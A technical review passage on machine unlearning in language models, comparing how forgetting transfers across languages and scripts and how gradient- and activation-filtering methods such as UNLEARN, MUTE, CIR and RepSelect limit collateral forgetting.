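When the aim was to remove a fact in every language, Shao and colleagues trained a reference model without the forgotten facts. They did not train one for removal in a single language, because a model that learns a fact in nine languages may well be able to give it in the tenth. Similarly, a model retrained without the German encyclopedia might still be able to give many of its facts in German, having learned them from English text, so making the model fail on those facts in German would go further than retraining.

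Separate averages for each language can also hide how many facts remain available. Suppose a model loses half of the facts it was meant to forget in each of two languages. Someone who asks in both languages can still obtain every fact if the lost halves are different, but only half of the facts if they are the same. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues propose measures of whether unlearning removes the same information consistently across pairs of languages.

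### Comparison with the gradient overlaps

Besides English, only German and Russian appear in both Sondej and Yang's gradient comparisons and Xiang and colleagues' experiments. In the gradient comparisons, the overlap with the English Paris fact was 54% for German and 16% for Russian. When the five-language Qwen model unlearned in English, its German score fell 51% as much as its English score, and its Russian score fell 22% as much.

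The close agreement is probably a coincidence. One set of figures comes from a single gradient for one fact in a small Llama model, and the other from many steps of DPO on 40 questions in Qwen. In Gemma, the corresponding figures were 76% and 42%. The order was the same in both models, but with only two languages, a guess would have had an even chance of being right.

The Turkish result counts against Sondej and Yang's explanation that transfer depends on similar words. Turkish shares few everyday words with English and usually expresses "is" with a suffix or leaves it out, yet it lost as much as German did. Shared names fit this result better, but neither names nor syntax can explain the very low gradient overlap for Portuguese. Averages over many questions can show a tendency for a pair of languages without predicting what happens to a single sentence.

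A direct test would compute gradient overlaps for the TOFU questions in each pair of languages and compare them with the measured transfer. The test should use gradient ascent, because the overlap does not describe an update that also trains the model to refuse.

### Facts learned in fine-tuning

Most of this evidence comes from facts that researchers inserted by fine-tuning, often in one language, but the model learns the Paris fact from many texts in many languages throughout pretraining. It might store such a fact partly in a form shared across languages and partly in each language separately. If so, unlearning it in English would leave more of it behind than unlearning an inserted fact would.

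The Qwen results give some evidence against a large effect of this kind. When the model learned about the authors in all five languages instead of one, the transfer from English stayed about the same in German (45 points instead of 41) and Turkish (49 instead of 55), and rose in Russian (19 instead of 10). But the five versions were exact translations, and the model learned them together in a short round of training, which may have helped it connect them. Facts from pretraining appear in different contexts in each language, and some appear in only a few languages. Xiang and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for knowledge from pretraining.

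## Removing the shared and the language-specific parts of a fact

Unlearning a fact in one language often weakens it in others without removing it. The model might store the fact once for all languages, separately for each language, or partly in both ways. Researchers can test this by removing part of the model and checking in which languages it loses the fact.

Liu and colleagues ran such a test on whole relations. They found the neurons for each relation using only English prompts, then switched those neurons off and asked the questions in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. Accuracy fell in nearly every language, though the evidence is weaker for Chinese and Japanese because the model already answered poorly in them. Individual people and places may also have their own neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports that suppressing a few early-layer neurons in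 Qwen2.5-7B impairs recall of facts about one entity.

Lizzo and Heck tried to separate the part of a fact that all languages share from the part specific to one language, using a method called subspace projection. Neither of the experiments above does this.

### How subspace projection works

A subspace here is the set of all weight changes that a few basic directions can produce. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2024) introduced the method for whole tasks, such as solving maths word problems. The method has three steps.

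1. Find the directions that the task uses. The researchers replace the pretrained weights with random ones and train on the task one layer at a time, with the other layers frozen. Each trained matrix T is the product of two thin matrices, which limits it to a few independent directions (16 in their experiments).
2. Separate the directions that the task shares with a related task. The first step also gives a matrix for the related task. The researchers split both matrices into singular vectors, the basic directions that make up a matrix. From each singular vector v of the target task, they subtract its projection onto every singular vector u of the related task: v′ = v − Σ [(v · u)/(u · u)] u.
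3. Rebuild a matrix T′ from the remaining directions and subtract it from the pretrained weights: W − T′.

For example, if v is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the related task uses only (1, 0, 0), the second step leaves (0, 0.6, 0). Filters that protect unrelated facts use the same idea.

On Llama 2 70B, removing maths word problems without the second step lowered the score on them from 0.48 to 0.02 but also lowered the score on plain arithmetic from 0.99 to 0.63. With the second step, the word problem score fell to 0.09 and the arithmetic score was still 0.96. Removal with the second step worked much less well on arithmetic, whose score fell only to 0.83. Lizzo and Heck suggest that word problems use nearly everything that arithmetic uses, so protecting word problems leaves little of arithmetic to remove.

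It is unclear why the first step finds the right directions. A network trained from random weights need not use the same coordinates as the pretrained one, so T may not line up with where W stores the task.

### TOFU in seven versions

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, applied the method to their own translations of TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese. They also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters, which made seven versions including the English original. Bilingual reviewers checked 400 examples of each new version and found the facts intact in 93–99% of them.

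The researchers used models from the Llama and Mistral families and Aya 23, which was built to be multilingual. They made each model forget 20 of the 200 invented authors in one version and tested it in the others. They compared UNLEARN with six methods: preference optimization, gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, KL minimisation and FLAT. KL minimisation is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set, and FLAT adjusts the loss using only the forget set.

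They used TOFU's two summary scores. One of them, utility, is the harmonic mean of nine scores on retained authors, real authors and world facts. A harmonic mean falls sharply if any one score is close to zero, so eight scores of 0.6 and one of 0.01 give a utility of only 0.08.

Forget quality is calculated from the truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a correct one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the truth ratios of two models across the forget set. Forget quality is the test's p-value, which is close to 0 when the two models clearly differ.

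Lizzo and Heck must have compared the unlearned model with a model that was not trained on the forgotten authors, as Maini and colleagues do, although they write that they compare it with the original model. Comparing with the original model would give a model that had forgotten nothing a perfect score of 1, because it would match itself, but their original models score close to 0. Their later paper on privacy also describes the comparison as being with a model that was not trained on the forgotten authors.

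They also attribute their pass mark of 0.1 to Maini and colleagues' TOFU, which uses 0.05. In English, FLAT scored between 0.069 and 0.084 on three models, so it fails at 0.1 but would pass at 0.05.

A pass means only that the test found no clear difference from a model never trained on the authors. A model can fail without retaining the facts, because one that writes gibberish also differs from that reference model. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that the result also depends strongly on whether the test uses the original answers or paraphrases.

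### Six methods fail in Spanish

The table shows Llama 3 after unlearning in English.

| Method | Forget quality in English | Utility in English | Forget quality in Spanish | Utility in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | <0.001 | 0.62 | <0.001 | 0.59 |
| Preference optimization | <0.001 | 0.54 | <0.001 | 0.05 |
| Gradient ascent | <0.001 | 0.00 | <0.001 | 0.00 |
| KL minimisation | <0.001 | 0.00 | <0.001 | 0.05 |
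| Gradient difference | <0.001 | 0.59 | <0.001 | 0.05 |
| NPO | 0.029 | 0.23 | <0.001 | 0.09 |
| FLAT | 0.084 | 0.61 | <0.001 | 0.42 |
| UNLEARN | 0.257 | 0.60 | 0.197 | 0.51 |

Only UNLEARN passes in Spanish, whichever pass mark is used, and the same is true in Mixtral and Aya 23. In Llama 2 and Mistral, which had little or no multilingual training, no method passes in Spanish, even when the unlearning was in Spanish.

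Most of the failures came with a collapse in Spanish utility, so these methods did not simply leave the Spanish facts alone. In Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues' experiments, gradient difference did much less damage, lowering the score for answers about retained authors in other languages only from 0.95 to 0.87. The settings used for the competing methods may therefore explain part of UNLEARN's lead. Lizzo and Heck tested their own method, on which they have filed a patent application, so a comparison by another group would be more convincing.

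### Hindi in two scripts

UNLEARN's success depended on the language and script. The next table gives the forget quality for Llama 3, with results above 0.1 in bold.

| Unlearned in | English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi script | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | **0.257** | **0.197** | **0.249** | 0.040 | **0.174** |
| Spanish | **0.182** | **0.271** | **0.193** | <0.001 | 0.035 |
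| Italian | **0.216** | **0.195** | **0.284** | <0.001 | 0.014 |
| Hindi script | 0.002 | <0.001 | <0.001 | **0.154** | 0.090 |
| Romanised Hindi | **0.112** | 0.072 | 0.052 | **0.153** | **0.187** |

After unlearning in English, the model passed in romanised Hindi but failed in Hindi script, although the two versions contain the same sentences. Aya 23 showed the same pattern in Chinese, scoring 0.046 in Chinese characters and 0.153 in Latin letters. Lizzo and Heck conclude that part of the model's knowledge of a fact is tied to the script. The spelling of the authors' names might again explain the difference.

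The p-values of 0.040 and 0.174 make the difference in forgetting look larger than it is, because p-values don't measure the amount of forgetting. With 400 questions for each model, p is roughly 2 exp(−400D²), where D is the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions of truth ratios. By this formula, unlearning in English reduced the gap from 31 percentage points to 10 in Hindi script and from 26 to 8 in romanised Hindi. It therefore closed roughly two thirds of the gap in both scripts, although the results fall on either side of the pass mark of about 9 points.

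Utility fell most where forgetting was weakest. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 kept 97% of its utility in English, 78% in romanised Hindi and 69% in Hindi script.

Newer models did better in most comparisons. In Llama 4, for example, unlearning in English gave 0.085 in Hindi script and 0.095 in romanised Hindi, nearly eliminating the difference between the scripts. But some of the published figures need checking. The forget quality for Mixtral, unlearned and tested in English, is 0.334 in one table and 0.215 in another. For all nine combinations of English, Spanish and Italian, its successor Magistral scores exactly 0.010 higher, which separate runs would be very unlikely to produce.

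### Unlearning in several languages at once

Lizzo and Heck also unlearned in every version except one and tested the model in the version left out. In Llama 4, this raised forget quality in Spanish to 0.423, compared with at most 0.218 after unlearning in only one other version. In Hindi script it rose to 0.123, above the pass mark.

The shared part of the updates may add up across languages, as it does across the facts in a large forget set. Suppose each language's update has a shared part and a private part of equal length, and the private parts are at right angles to one another. The shared part then makes up half of the squared length of one language's update, but 80% of the squared length of the average of four languages' updates.

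Joint unlearning was not always better. In Aya 23, it gave 0.165 in Spanish, less than the 0.248 from unlearning in English alone. The Hindi result is also uncertain, because two tables give different figures for how well unlearning in romanised Hindi works on Hindi script in Llama 4. If the correct figure is 0.085, joint unlearning was better, but if it is 0.285, unlearning in romanised Hindi alone was much better. Joint unlearning also used several times as many examples as unlearning in one language.

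### Removing one part at a time

For a more direct test, Lizzo and Heck found the directions used for the facts in each language and extracted the part common to all the languages, which they call an interlingua. The rest of each language's directions is its residual. They then removed either the interlingua or a single language's residual.

| Part removed | Forgetting | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part | Passes in every language | Stays high |
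| One language's residual | Passes in that language, little or none in others | Falls modestly in that language, almost unchanged in others |

This is the best available evidence that a fact has both a shared and a language-specific part. It also suggests that recall in a given language needs both, since removing either part was enough to make the fact unavailable in that language. If the parts were separate copies, the model could still have used the remaining one. The shared part might hold the link between the author and the fact, while the residual connects it to the words of one language.

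A residual could also represent something less specific, such as the model's ability to answer this kind of question in Hindi. The modest loss of utility is evidence against the broadest version of that explanation. A stronger control would remove a residual computed from a different group of authors and check that the first group's facts survive. Lizzo and Heck report the ablations in a chart and a short description, without a table of values. The uncertainty about the first step of UNLEARN also applies here.

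They also used t-SNE to plot the directions for all the languages on a plane, and the directions overlapped. This is weaker evidence, because t-SNE preserves near neighbours but can distort larger distances.

### Erasing at a single layer

Another approach is to look for the shared part at a certain depth in the network. Xiang and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning shows up mainly in late layers. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) introduce MUTE, a method that restricts the update to one layer where languages resemble each other most.

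They use two measurements to choose the layer. The first, centred kernel alignment, compares the pattern of similarities among a set of questions with the pattern among their translations. The second is the average similarity between two sentences with different meanings in the same language, minus the average between two such sentences in different languages. It is close to zero when the vectors do not cluster by language. Suitable layers score above average on the first measurement and close to the minimum on the second.

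For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this gave layers 8 to 23. The choice involves some judgement, because the researchers set the threshold for closeness to the minimum separately for each model, after looking at its curve.

They fine-tuned the models on exam questions in several languages, then unlearned high-school chemistry in English, Spanish and Portuguese while trying to keep history and law. The table gives the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B after RMU at different layers. The averages include German, French, Hindi and Italian, which were not used for unlearning.

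| Layer changed | Chemistry | History and law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 59% |
| 2 | 1% | 22% |
| 9 (chosen) | 1% | 55% |
| 16 | 0% | 57% |
| 30 | 74% | 59% |

Changing layer 2 removed chemistry knowledge but severely reduced performance in the languages not used for unlearning. In Italian, accuracy on history and law fell from 62% to 0%. Changing layer 30 had almost no effect. Changing middle layers gave the desired result in every language tested. Unlearning with German, French and Italian worked about as well.

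For comparison, gradient ascent on all layers in the same three languages either left 56% accuracy in chemistry or cut accuracy in history and law to 20%, depending on the learning rate.

The evidence for the selection rule itself is weaker. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rule selects layer 19, where RMU lowered accuracy from 43% to 16% in chemistry and from 15% to 13% in history and law. At layer 12, which the rule excludes, RMU lowered accuracy to 2% in chemistry and 12% in history and law. The pattern also depends on the unlearning method. In Llama, SimNPO did nearly as well at a shallow layer as at layer 9, while SLUG, which changes the weights in a single step, reduced accuracy in both subjects to zero at layer 9. At layer 20, its chosen layer, SLUG still left accuracy at 35% in chemistry and only 31% in history and law.

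Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu argue that MUTE removes the knowledge instead of suppressing it at the output. They decoded the vectors in the middle of the model into answers and found that the probability of the correct English answer had fallen from 29% to 1.5%. But guessing among four options would give 25%, and the model gave the correct answer 23% before it was fine-tuned on these questions. Both 1.5% and an accuracy near zero are far below that. A model that lacked the chemistry but could still answer exam questions should do better, so the update has probably disrupted how the model processes chemistry questions. Retraining on other chemistry questions would be a better test of removal, especially since Deeb and Roger recovered most of what RMU had hidden.

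### Why forgetting in one language does not establish privacy

In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck draw on their translated TOFU results to distinguish behavioural forgetting, where a model fails a particular set of questions, from inaccessibility, where nobody can recover the information through any of a stated range of access paths. An access path is a means of recovering the information, such as a paraphrase, a translation, another script, a coded question or an attack designed to extract the answer.

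A single model that passes in English but still reveals a fact in Hindi would be enough to support their argument that passing in English does not establish privacy. They recommend reporting which access paths each benchmark has tested, starting with the original questions, then changes of wording or language, and finally deliberate attempts to recover the fact. A model that passes every test might still reveal the fact in a way nobody tried.

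The logic is sound, but their own evidence illustrates it only indirectly. A forget quality of 0.040 in Hindi script shows that the model differs from one that was not trained on the authors, but not that a person could get a forgotten fact by asking in Hindi. Lu and Koehn's experiment is a clearer example, because their model kept giving false answers in another language after unlearning in English seemed to have worked. Hwang and colleagues measured persistence across pairs of languages more directly. After NPO, their persistence score was between 0.05 and 0.18 for the smallest forget sets and reached 0.44 for larger ones.

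### Removal everywhere or in one language

A developer who has to erase a home address in every language can try to remove the part of the fact that the languages share, or unlearn it in many languages at once. Either way, the update has to change what the fact shares with its translations but not what it shares with other facts. The high overlap between the Paris and Madrid facts suggests that these may be largely the same directions.

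Shao and colleagues measured collateral forgetting with a word-overlap score from 0 to 1. After unlearning with NPO in one language, the score for facts similar to the forgotten ones fell only from 0.76 to 0.74 in that language, but it fell to 0.39 in the other nine. The training had protected those facts only in the language used for unlearning.

Under the six methods, the forgotten facts scored on average between 0.04 and 0.16 in the other languages. A model that had never seen them scored 0.21, so on average the methods removed more than retraining would have. But the scores differed widely between pairs of languages. With gradient difference, the facts still scored 0.52 in English after unlearning in Bengali, but only 0.01 in Bengali after unlearning in English.

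Removing a fact in only one language was harder. Even with the best of the six methods, the facts' score in the languages that were supposed to keep them fell from 0.81 to 0.18. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu got the opposite result when they applied gradient ascent in Hindi alone. Accuracy on chemistry fell from 64% to 2% in Hindi and changed by less than one point in six other languages, although accuracy on history and law in Hindi also fell, from 23% to 11%. Hindi may be unusually easy to isolate, since unlearning in Hindi script also transferred poorly in Lizzo and Heck's experiments.

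Even a perfect removal in one language leaves the fact available to anyone who asks in another. That is acceptable in a licence dispute over a German encyclopedia but useless when the fact is someone's home address. The developer also has to decide whether "in German" means the question, the answer or both, because a model may retrieve a fact when asked in German but be able to state it only in English. When Shao and colleagues told their unlearned models to answer in a different language from the question, the average score for forgotten facts fell from 0.04 to 0.02 instead of rising, but those models had already lost most of the facts in every language. The same test on a model that had lost only its German residual would show whether it could still retrieve the fact when asked in German.

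## Filtering shared directions out of the update

If shared directions cause collateral forgetting, removing them from the update should reduce it while still letting the model forget the target fact. Several unlearning methods try this, so their results are also evidence about whether this explanation is right. Some filter individual weights, some remove the gradients of retained facts from the update, and others remove directions from the activations and output gradients that make up every weight gradient.

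### Masking individual weights

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, introduced disruption masking, which changes a weight only if the change should also help on retained text. Let u be the weight's gradient for the unlearning loss, which is the ordinary loss on the forget set with its sign flipped, and let r be its gradient for the retain loss. The filtered gradient is

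u if u and r have the same sign, and 0 otherwise.

A descent step moves the weight by −ηu, which changes the retain loss by about −ηur. This change is negative when u and r have the same sign, so to first order no weight change allowed by the mask can increase the retain loss. The method uses a running average over many batches for r, so that the mask does not depend on a single batch.

The masking rule is stricter than necessary because it discards a harmful change to one weight even when changes to other weights would cancel the harm. If the forget and retain gradients were unrelated, their signs would disagree for about half of the weights. The mask would then remove about half of the forgetting, even though the unfiltered step would have done almost no damage.

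MUDMAN combines the mask with two other techniques. It regularly trains a copy of the model on the forget set, as an attacker would, and computes the unlearning gradient on that copy. It also rescales this gradient to a constant length. Sondej and colleagues used MUDMAN to make models with 14 million to one billion parameters unlearn Python code and biology, then tried to restore the forgotten material by further training. MUDMAN did 40% better than an adapted version of TAR. When they switched off one component at a time, they found that most of this advantage came from the mask.

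This is good evidence that avoiding harmful weight changes allows more lasting forgetting for the same damage. But we can learn little from it about facts close to the forgotten ones. The retained text was Wikipedia articles or a general text collection, and in the biology experiment the researchers left biology and health questions out of the exam used to check for damage.

### Projecting away from retained facts

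A-GEM, a technique for teaching a network new tasks without losing old ones, removes a whole direction from the update. If G_A is the gradient for the fact to be forgotten and G_B the gradient for a retained fact, the filtered gradient is

G_A − [(G_A · G_B) / (G_B · G_B)] G_B.

This direction is orthogonal to G_B, so a small step along it leaves the loss on B unchanged. A-GEM makes this correction only when the original step would have increased the loss on B.

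The four-coordinate example shows what happens to a fact outside the retain set. Suppose A is the Paris fact, B is the Madrid fact, and C is a fact about a third capital.

| | Activation | Output gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Fact A, to be forgotten | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0, 0) |
| Fact B, in the retain set | (3, 0, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 1, 0) |
| Fact C, not in the retain set | (3, 0, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 1) |

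Each gradient has a squared length of 50, and any two have an inner product of 36. The projection therefore subtracts 0.72 G_B from G_A. Per unit of step size, the effect on A falls from 50 to 50 − 0.72 × 36 = 24.08, and the effect on B falls from 36 to zero. The effect on C falls only to 36 − 0.72 × 36 = 10.08, which is 42% of the remaining effect on A. Similarly, in Dolgova and Stich's simplified model, training on retained examples protected those examples but not new ones like them.

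Projecting away from more retained capitals reduces the effect on C to 9% of the effect on A with ten facts like B, and to 1% with a hundred. The effect on A levels off at 14, the contribution of its three unshared weights (2² + 3² + 1²). In a real model, however, each of those hundred gradients has as many numbers as the model has weights.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, developed a cheaper version for language models. They prove that a small update leaves the loss on every retained example unchanged, to first order, exactly when it is at right angles to all of their gradients. If the columns of a matrix U span those gradients, the projection is

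P = I − U(UᵀHU)⁻¹UᵀH.

I is the identity matrix, and H is a diagonal matrix that adjusts lengths and angles for Adam's rescaling of each weight. Setting H = I gives the ordinary projection. The update is

W ← W − ρ [P g_f + (I − P) g_r],

where ρ is the step size, g_f is the gradient of the unlearning loss and g_r the gradient of the retain loss. The model thus unlearns only outside the retained directions and trains on retained data only within them.

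The implementation differs from the theorem in several ways. U contains only a few directions, estimated from small batches, and the method filters gradients only in the last few layers and the output stage. The retained gradients come from a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The penalty's gradient is zero until the model changes, so the projection removes nothing at first. Adam also mixes the filtered gradient with earlier ones, so the actual step is only approximately orthogonal to the retained gradients.

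### Results with retained gradients removed

Zhou and colleagues added the projection to eight unlearning methods on TOFU, with three model sizes and three sizes of forget set, for 72 comparisons. They measured how easily they could extract the correct answers from each model. Answers about retained authors became easier to extract in 66 comparisons, as intended. Forgetting improved in 38, stayed the same in 13 and got worse in 21.

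The table shows some results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 after it unlearned 10% of the authors. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.87 on the retained authors and 0.89 on the authors to be forgotten. UNDIAL lowers the scores the model gives to unwanted answers, then trains the model on its own adjusted predictions.

| Method | Retained authors | Retained, with projection | Forgotten authors | Forgotten, with projection |
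|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| NPO | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| SimNPO | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| UNDIAL | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The projection undid most of the damage from UNDIAL but very little of the damage from gradient difference, even though the gradient account should describe gradient difference better. The choice of layers may be one reason. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, most of the harm from gradient ascent came from the earlier layers, which this projection does not filter.

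Removing shared directions is also hard to accept as the full explanation for SimNPO's improved forgetting, because removing part of a gradient makes each step weaker. Some of the improvement presumably comes from the forget and retain updates no longer opposing each other. In a test on the smallest model, projecting away from a single direction improved SimNPO's forgetting as much as projecting away from up to 32 directions.

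Zhou and colleagues argue that the projection does not weaken forgetting. They prove that the filtered step still raises the loss on the forget set, unless the forget gradient lies entirely within the retained directions. But it raises the loss by less than the unfiltered step would. With one retained fact and an overlap of 0.84, as between Paris and Madrid, only 1 − 0.84² = 29% of the increase remains.

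The projection can also preserve knowledge that the model is supposed to lose, as it did for much of the hazardous knowledge tested by WMDP's cyber questions. Weighted gradient ascent alone reduced accuracy to about 25%, the level of guessing, on both these questions and a general exam. With the projection, the model scored 55% on the general exam, close to its original 58%, but its accuracy on the cyber questions fell only from 45% to 38%.

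### Filtering whole rows and columns

Sondej and Yang compared the two kinds of filter on the Paris fact. In one weight matrix, they measured how strongly the Paris update affected a paraphrase of the same fact, which they wanted the model to forget, and the Madrid fact, which they wanted it to keep. They used a third fact, "The capital of Italy is Rome", to decide what to remove from the update. The test resembles the example above, with Rome as B and Madrid as C.

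The effects on Madrid formed stripes along the rows and columns of the matrix, as expected from an outer-product gradient, in which a shared activation coordinate affects a whole column and a shared output coordinate affects a whole row. The exact weights within a stripe differed between Rome and Madrid, so a mask of individual weights based on Rome missed many that mattered for Madrid.

Removing whole rows and columns reduced the effect on Madrid from 33% to 5% of the effect on the paraphrase. Sondej and Yang do not make clear whether the 33% was measured with no filter or after filtering individual weights. This reduction is the most direct evidence that filtering can spare a neighbouring fact that wasn't used to build the filter. However, it comes from one matrix, one set of facts and a single gradient, without any unlearning. The ratio also doesn't show how much of the effect on the paraphrase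 remained after filtering.

Removing a row and a column of the weight gradient is the same as removing one coordinate from the output gradient and one from the activation. In the example, removing the first coordinate from both leaves A with an output gradient and an activation of (0, 1, 0, 0). A's weight gradient then has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1. The update has no effect on B or C, but its effect on A falls from 50 to 1, so the same amount of forgetting requires a step size 50 times as large.

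Curvature usually makes a larger step risky, but here the step is harmless to B and C. Both have a zero in the only activation coordinate that the update uses, so the matrix's output for them does not change. Projection away from G_B is less safe with a larger step, because it still changes the matrix's output for B and preserves B's loss only to first order.

In this example, filtering only the activations would also protect B and C, and would leave an effect of 5 on A instead of 1. The reason to filter the output gradients as well is that real filters are imperfect. If 30% of the unwanted effect gets past each filter, only 9% gets past both.

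### Collapsing common directions

In the example, the shared direction is a single coordinate. In a real network, one coordinate usually helps represent many things, so deleting it can also remove something specific to the target. Sondej and Yang therefore remove directions instead of coordinates, using a method called Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR). They assume that whatever is common to many of the training texts is irrelevant to any one fact.

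For each MLP module, CIR collects the activations from the forget set and computes their mean m and principal components v₁, v₂ and so on, the directions along which they vary most. It then removes the mean direction and the top k components from each activation a:

a′ = a − (a · m)m / |m|²

a″ = a′ − Σᵢ (a′ · vᵢ) vᵢ.

CIR filters the output gradients in the same way and builds the weight update from the filtered vectors. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the output gradients, although any number from 12 to 48 worked about as well. Removing only the mean, the component common to all the vectors, worked poorly, so directions that vary from sentence to sentence must matter too.

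They tested CIR on 112 biology questions and 165 computer security questions from WMDP that Llama-3.1-8B could answer better than by guessing. They had used none of these questions to develop the method. After unlearning, they retrained the model on other facts from the same field. Even then, CIR had lowered accuracy 80 times as much as the best competing method in biology and 30 times as much in computer security. They allowed CIR to raise the loss on ordinary text by only 0.1%, while its competitors could raise it by 3%.

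These ratios are so large because the competing methods caused almost no lasting drop in accuracy. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 percentage points, so a ratio of 80 means the best competitor lowered it by at most 1.25 points. CIR also used a different loss, which pushes each MLP module's output away from its original direction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

Sondej and Yang isolated the filter's effect in a smaller experiment. They used the loss from Circuit Breakers, an existing method that disrupts a model's internal vectors, with and without CIR's filter. They changed layers 6 to 12, allowed the same 0.5% damage both times and did no retain training. After retraining on other facts, accuracy on the computer-security questions was 57.2% without the filter and 43.7% with it. CIR's own loss lowered it further, to 37.4%. The filter also helped in each of the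 four other groups of layers they tried.

### RepSelect

In *RepSelect*, Sondej and colleagues weaken the common directions instead of removing them completely. They add up the weight gradients for the whole forget set and use a singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the total on both sides, the activations and the output gradients. The singular value λᵢ measures how much of the total gradient lies along direction vᵢ. The filtered activation is

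a′ = a − Σᵢ (1 − λ_min/λᵢ)(a · vᵢ) vᵢ,

where the sum covers the top 512 directions and λ_min is the smallest of their singular values. This divides the part of the activation along each direction by λᵢ/λ_min, so the strongest directions shrink most. The output gradients get the same treatment. The method then changes the weights in a single step.

Before computing the gradients, RepSelect trains a small temporary add-on to the model on the forget set, to bring out the behaviour that unlearning should remove. This step helped with removing harmful tendencies but made little difference for hazardous knowledge.

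To see how much the filter could achieve, suppose the forget set contains 100 facts like A, each with the same shared coordinate and its own private coordinate. The total gradient then has one singular value of about 601, which comes almost entirely from the shared part, and 99 singular values of 1.

| Effect per unit of step size | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| On each forgotten fact | 3,614 | 1.0 |
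| On a similar fact outside the forget set | 3,600 | 0.01 |

Filtering reduces the damage to the outside fact from 99.6% of the forgetting to 1%. The filter can find the shared direction without retained examples because the shared part dominates the total gradient. The filtered update again requires a much larger step.

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The five unlearning targets were WMDP's biology questions, its cyber questions, facts about ten famous people, answers that encourage cruelty to animals, and flattery of users. They compared RepSelect with gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL, and tuned each method's settings over 30 trials. Every method had the same limit on how much it could change the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. After the models were retrained on similar material, RepSelect's reduction in the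 probability of the unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times as large as the best competitor's, with a median of 10 times.

In Llama's biology results, for instance, RepSelect lowered the average probability of the correct answers to 2.0% before the retraining. After the retraining, it was 3.8%, compared with 14.8% for NPO and 16.8% for the original model, so most of RepSelect's forgetting lasted.

Two further experiments test the mechanism better. In the first, the researchers left out the filter, and the same procedure achieved almost no forgetting within the limit. In the second, they restricted the update to one band of directions at a time. Lower-variance bands generally produced more forgetting, and further training reversed less of it. The exception was animal cruelty in Qwen, where high-variance bands produced more forgetting at first, but further training reversed more of it.

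Limiting the update's effect on Wikipedia text may leave some of the damage undetected. When Sondej and colleagues raised the limit to 30 times its usual value, RepSelect's accuracy on the general exam MMLU fell from 71% to 49%, while the competing methods stayed at 68% or above. At the usual limit, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point in biology. Filtering therefore protected general knowledge when the update was small, but a strong filtered update lowered exam accuracy more than an unfiltered one with the same effect on Wikipedia text.

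### Are the high-variance directions the shared ones?

Sondej and colleagues argue that the top directions contain what the forget set shares with other text and the lower ones are specific to the forget set. Their measurements support only part of this claim. The table shows how much of the variation in layer 10 activations of Llama-3.1-8B each group of principal components accounts for on the biology data.

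| Components, by variance in the forget set | Share of forget-set variance | Share of retain-set variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 |
| 301–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 |

Each of the first ten components accounts for about 0.45% of the retain-set variance, roughly 13 times as much as each of the last hundred. But the top components account for even more of the variance in the forget set. The ratio of forget-set to retain-set variance is about 4 for the top components and 1.4 for the bottom ones, so the top components are the most characteristic of the forget set. This fits the broad terms they represent, such as "virus", which are common in both sets but more common in texts about biological hazards.

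A better explanation for the filter's success is that changing the top directions does a lot of damage relative to the forgetting it produces. Suppose that an unfiltered update moves the weights along each component in proportion to the square root of its forget-set variance, and that the damage is the squared movement times the retain-set variance. Within these 400 components, the first ten would then produce about 30% of the forgetting and 69% of the damage. Weakening the update along them would be worthwhile even though they are relatively specific to the forget set.

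Later experiments by Sondej and colleagues fit this explanation. The researchers show that the most efficient update divides each direction by its variance in the retain set, and they now recommend a version of RepSelect based on this result. When they tested Qwen on facts about famous people after retraining, the correct answers had a probability of 23.8% with this version, compared with 37.5% with the version that takes its directions from the forget set. On WMDP, the two versions differed by less than one percentage point.

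The paper guarantees that the filtered update would leave retained behaviour unchanged if all retained activations lay within the removed directions. This condition is not met, because the 400 components in the table account for only 28% of the retain-set variance. The other 72% lies outside them, where the update can still change retained behaviour for the worse.

### Extending the update instead

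*UIPE*, by Wang and colleagues, does the opposite of filtering. A model that has forgotten John's diabetes but not his insulin injections still gives the diagnosis away, so Wang and colleagues want forgetting to spread to facts with similar gradients. They take the weight change from an ordinary unlearning run and extend it:

θ_new = θ₀ + (1 + α)(θ_u − θ₀).

Here θ₀ is the original weights, θ_u is the weights after unlearning, and α sets how much further to move the weights. In an experiment with 12 invented people, this method reduced recall of both the targeted facts and the related ones, and made answers on a general test of truthfulness slightly worse.

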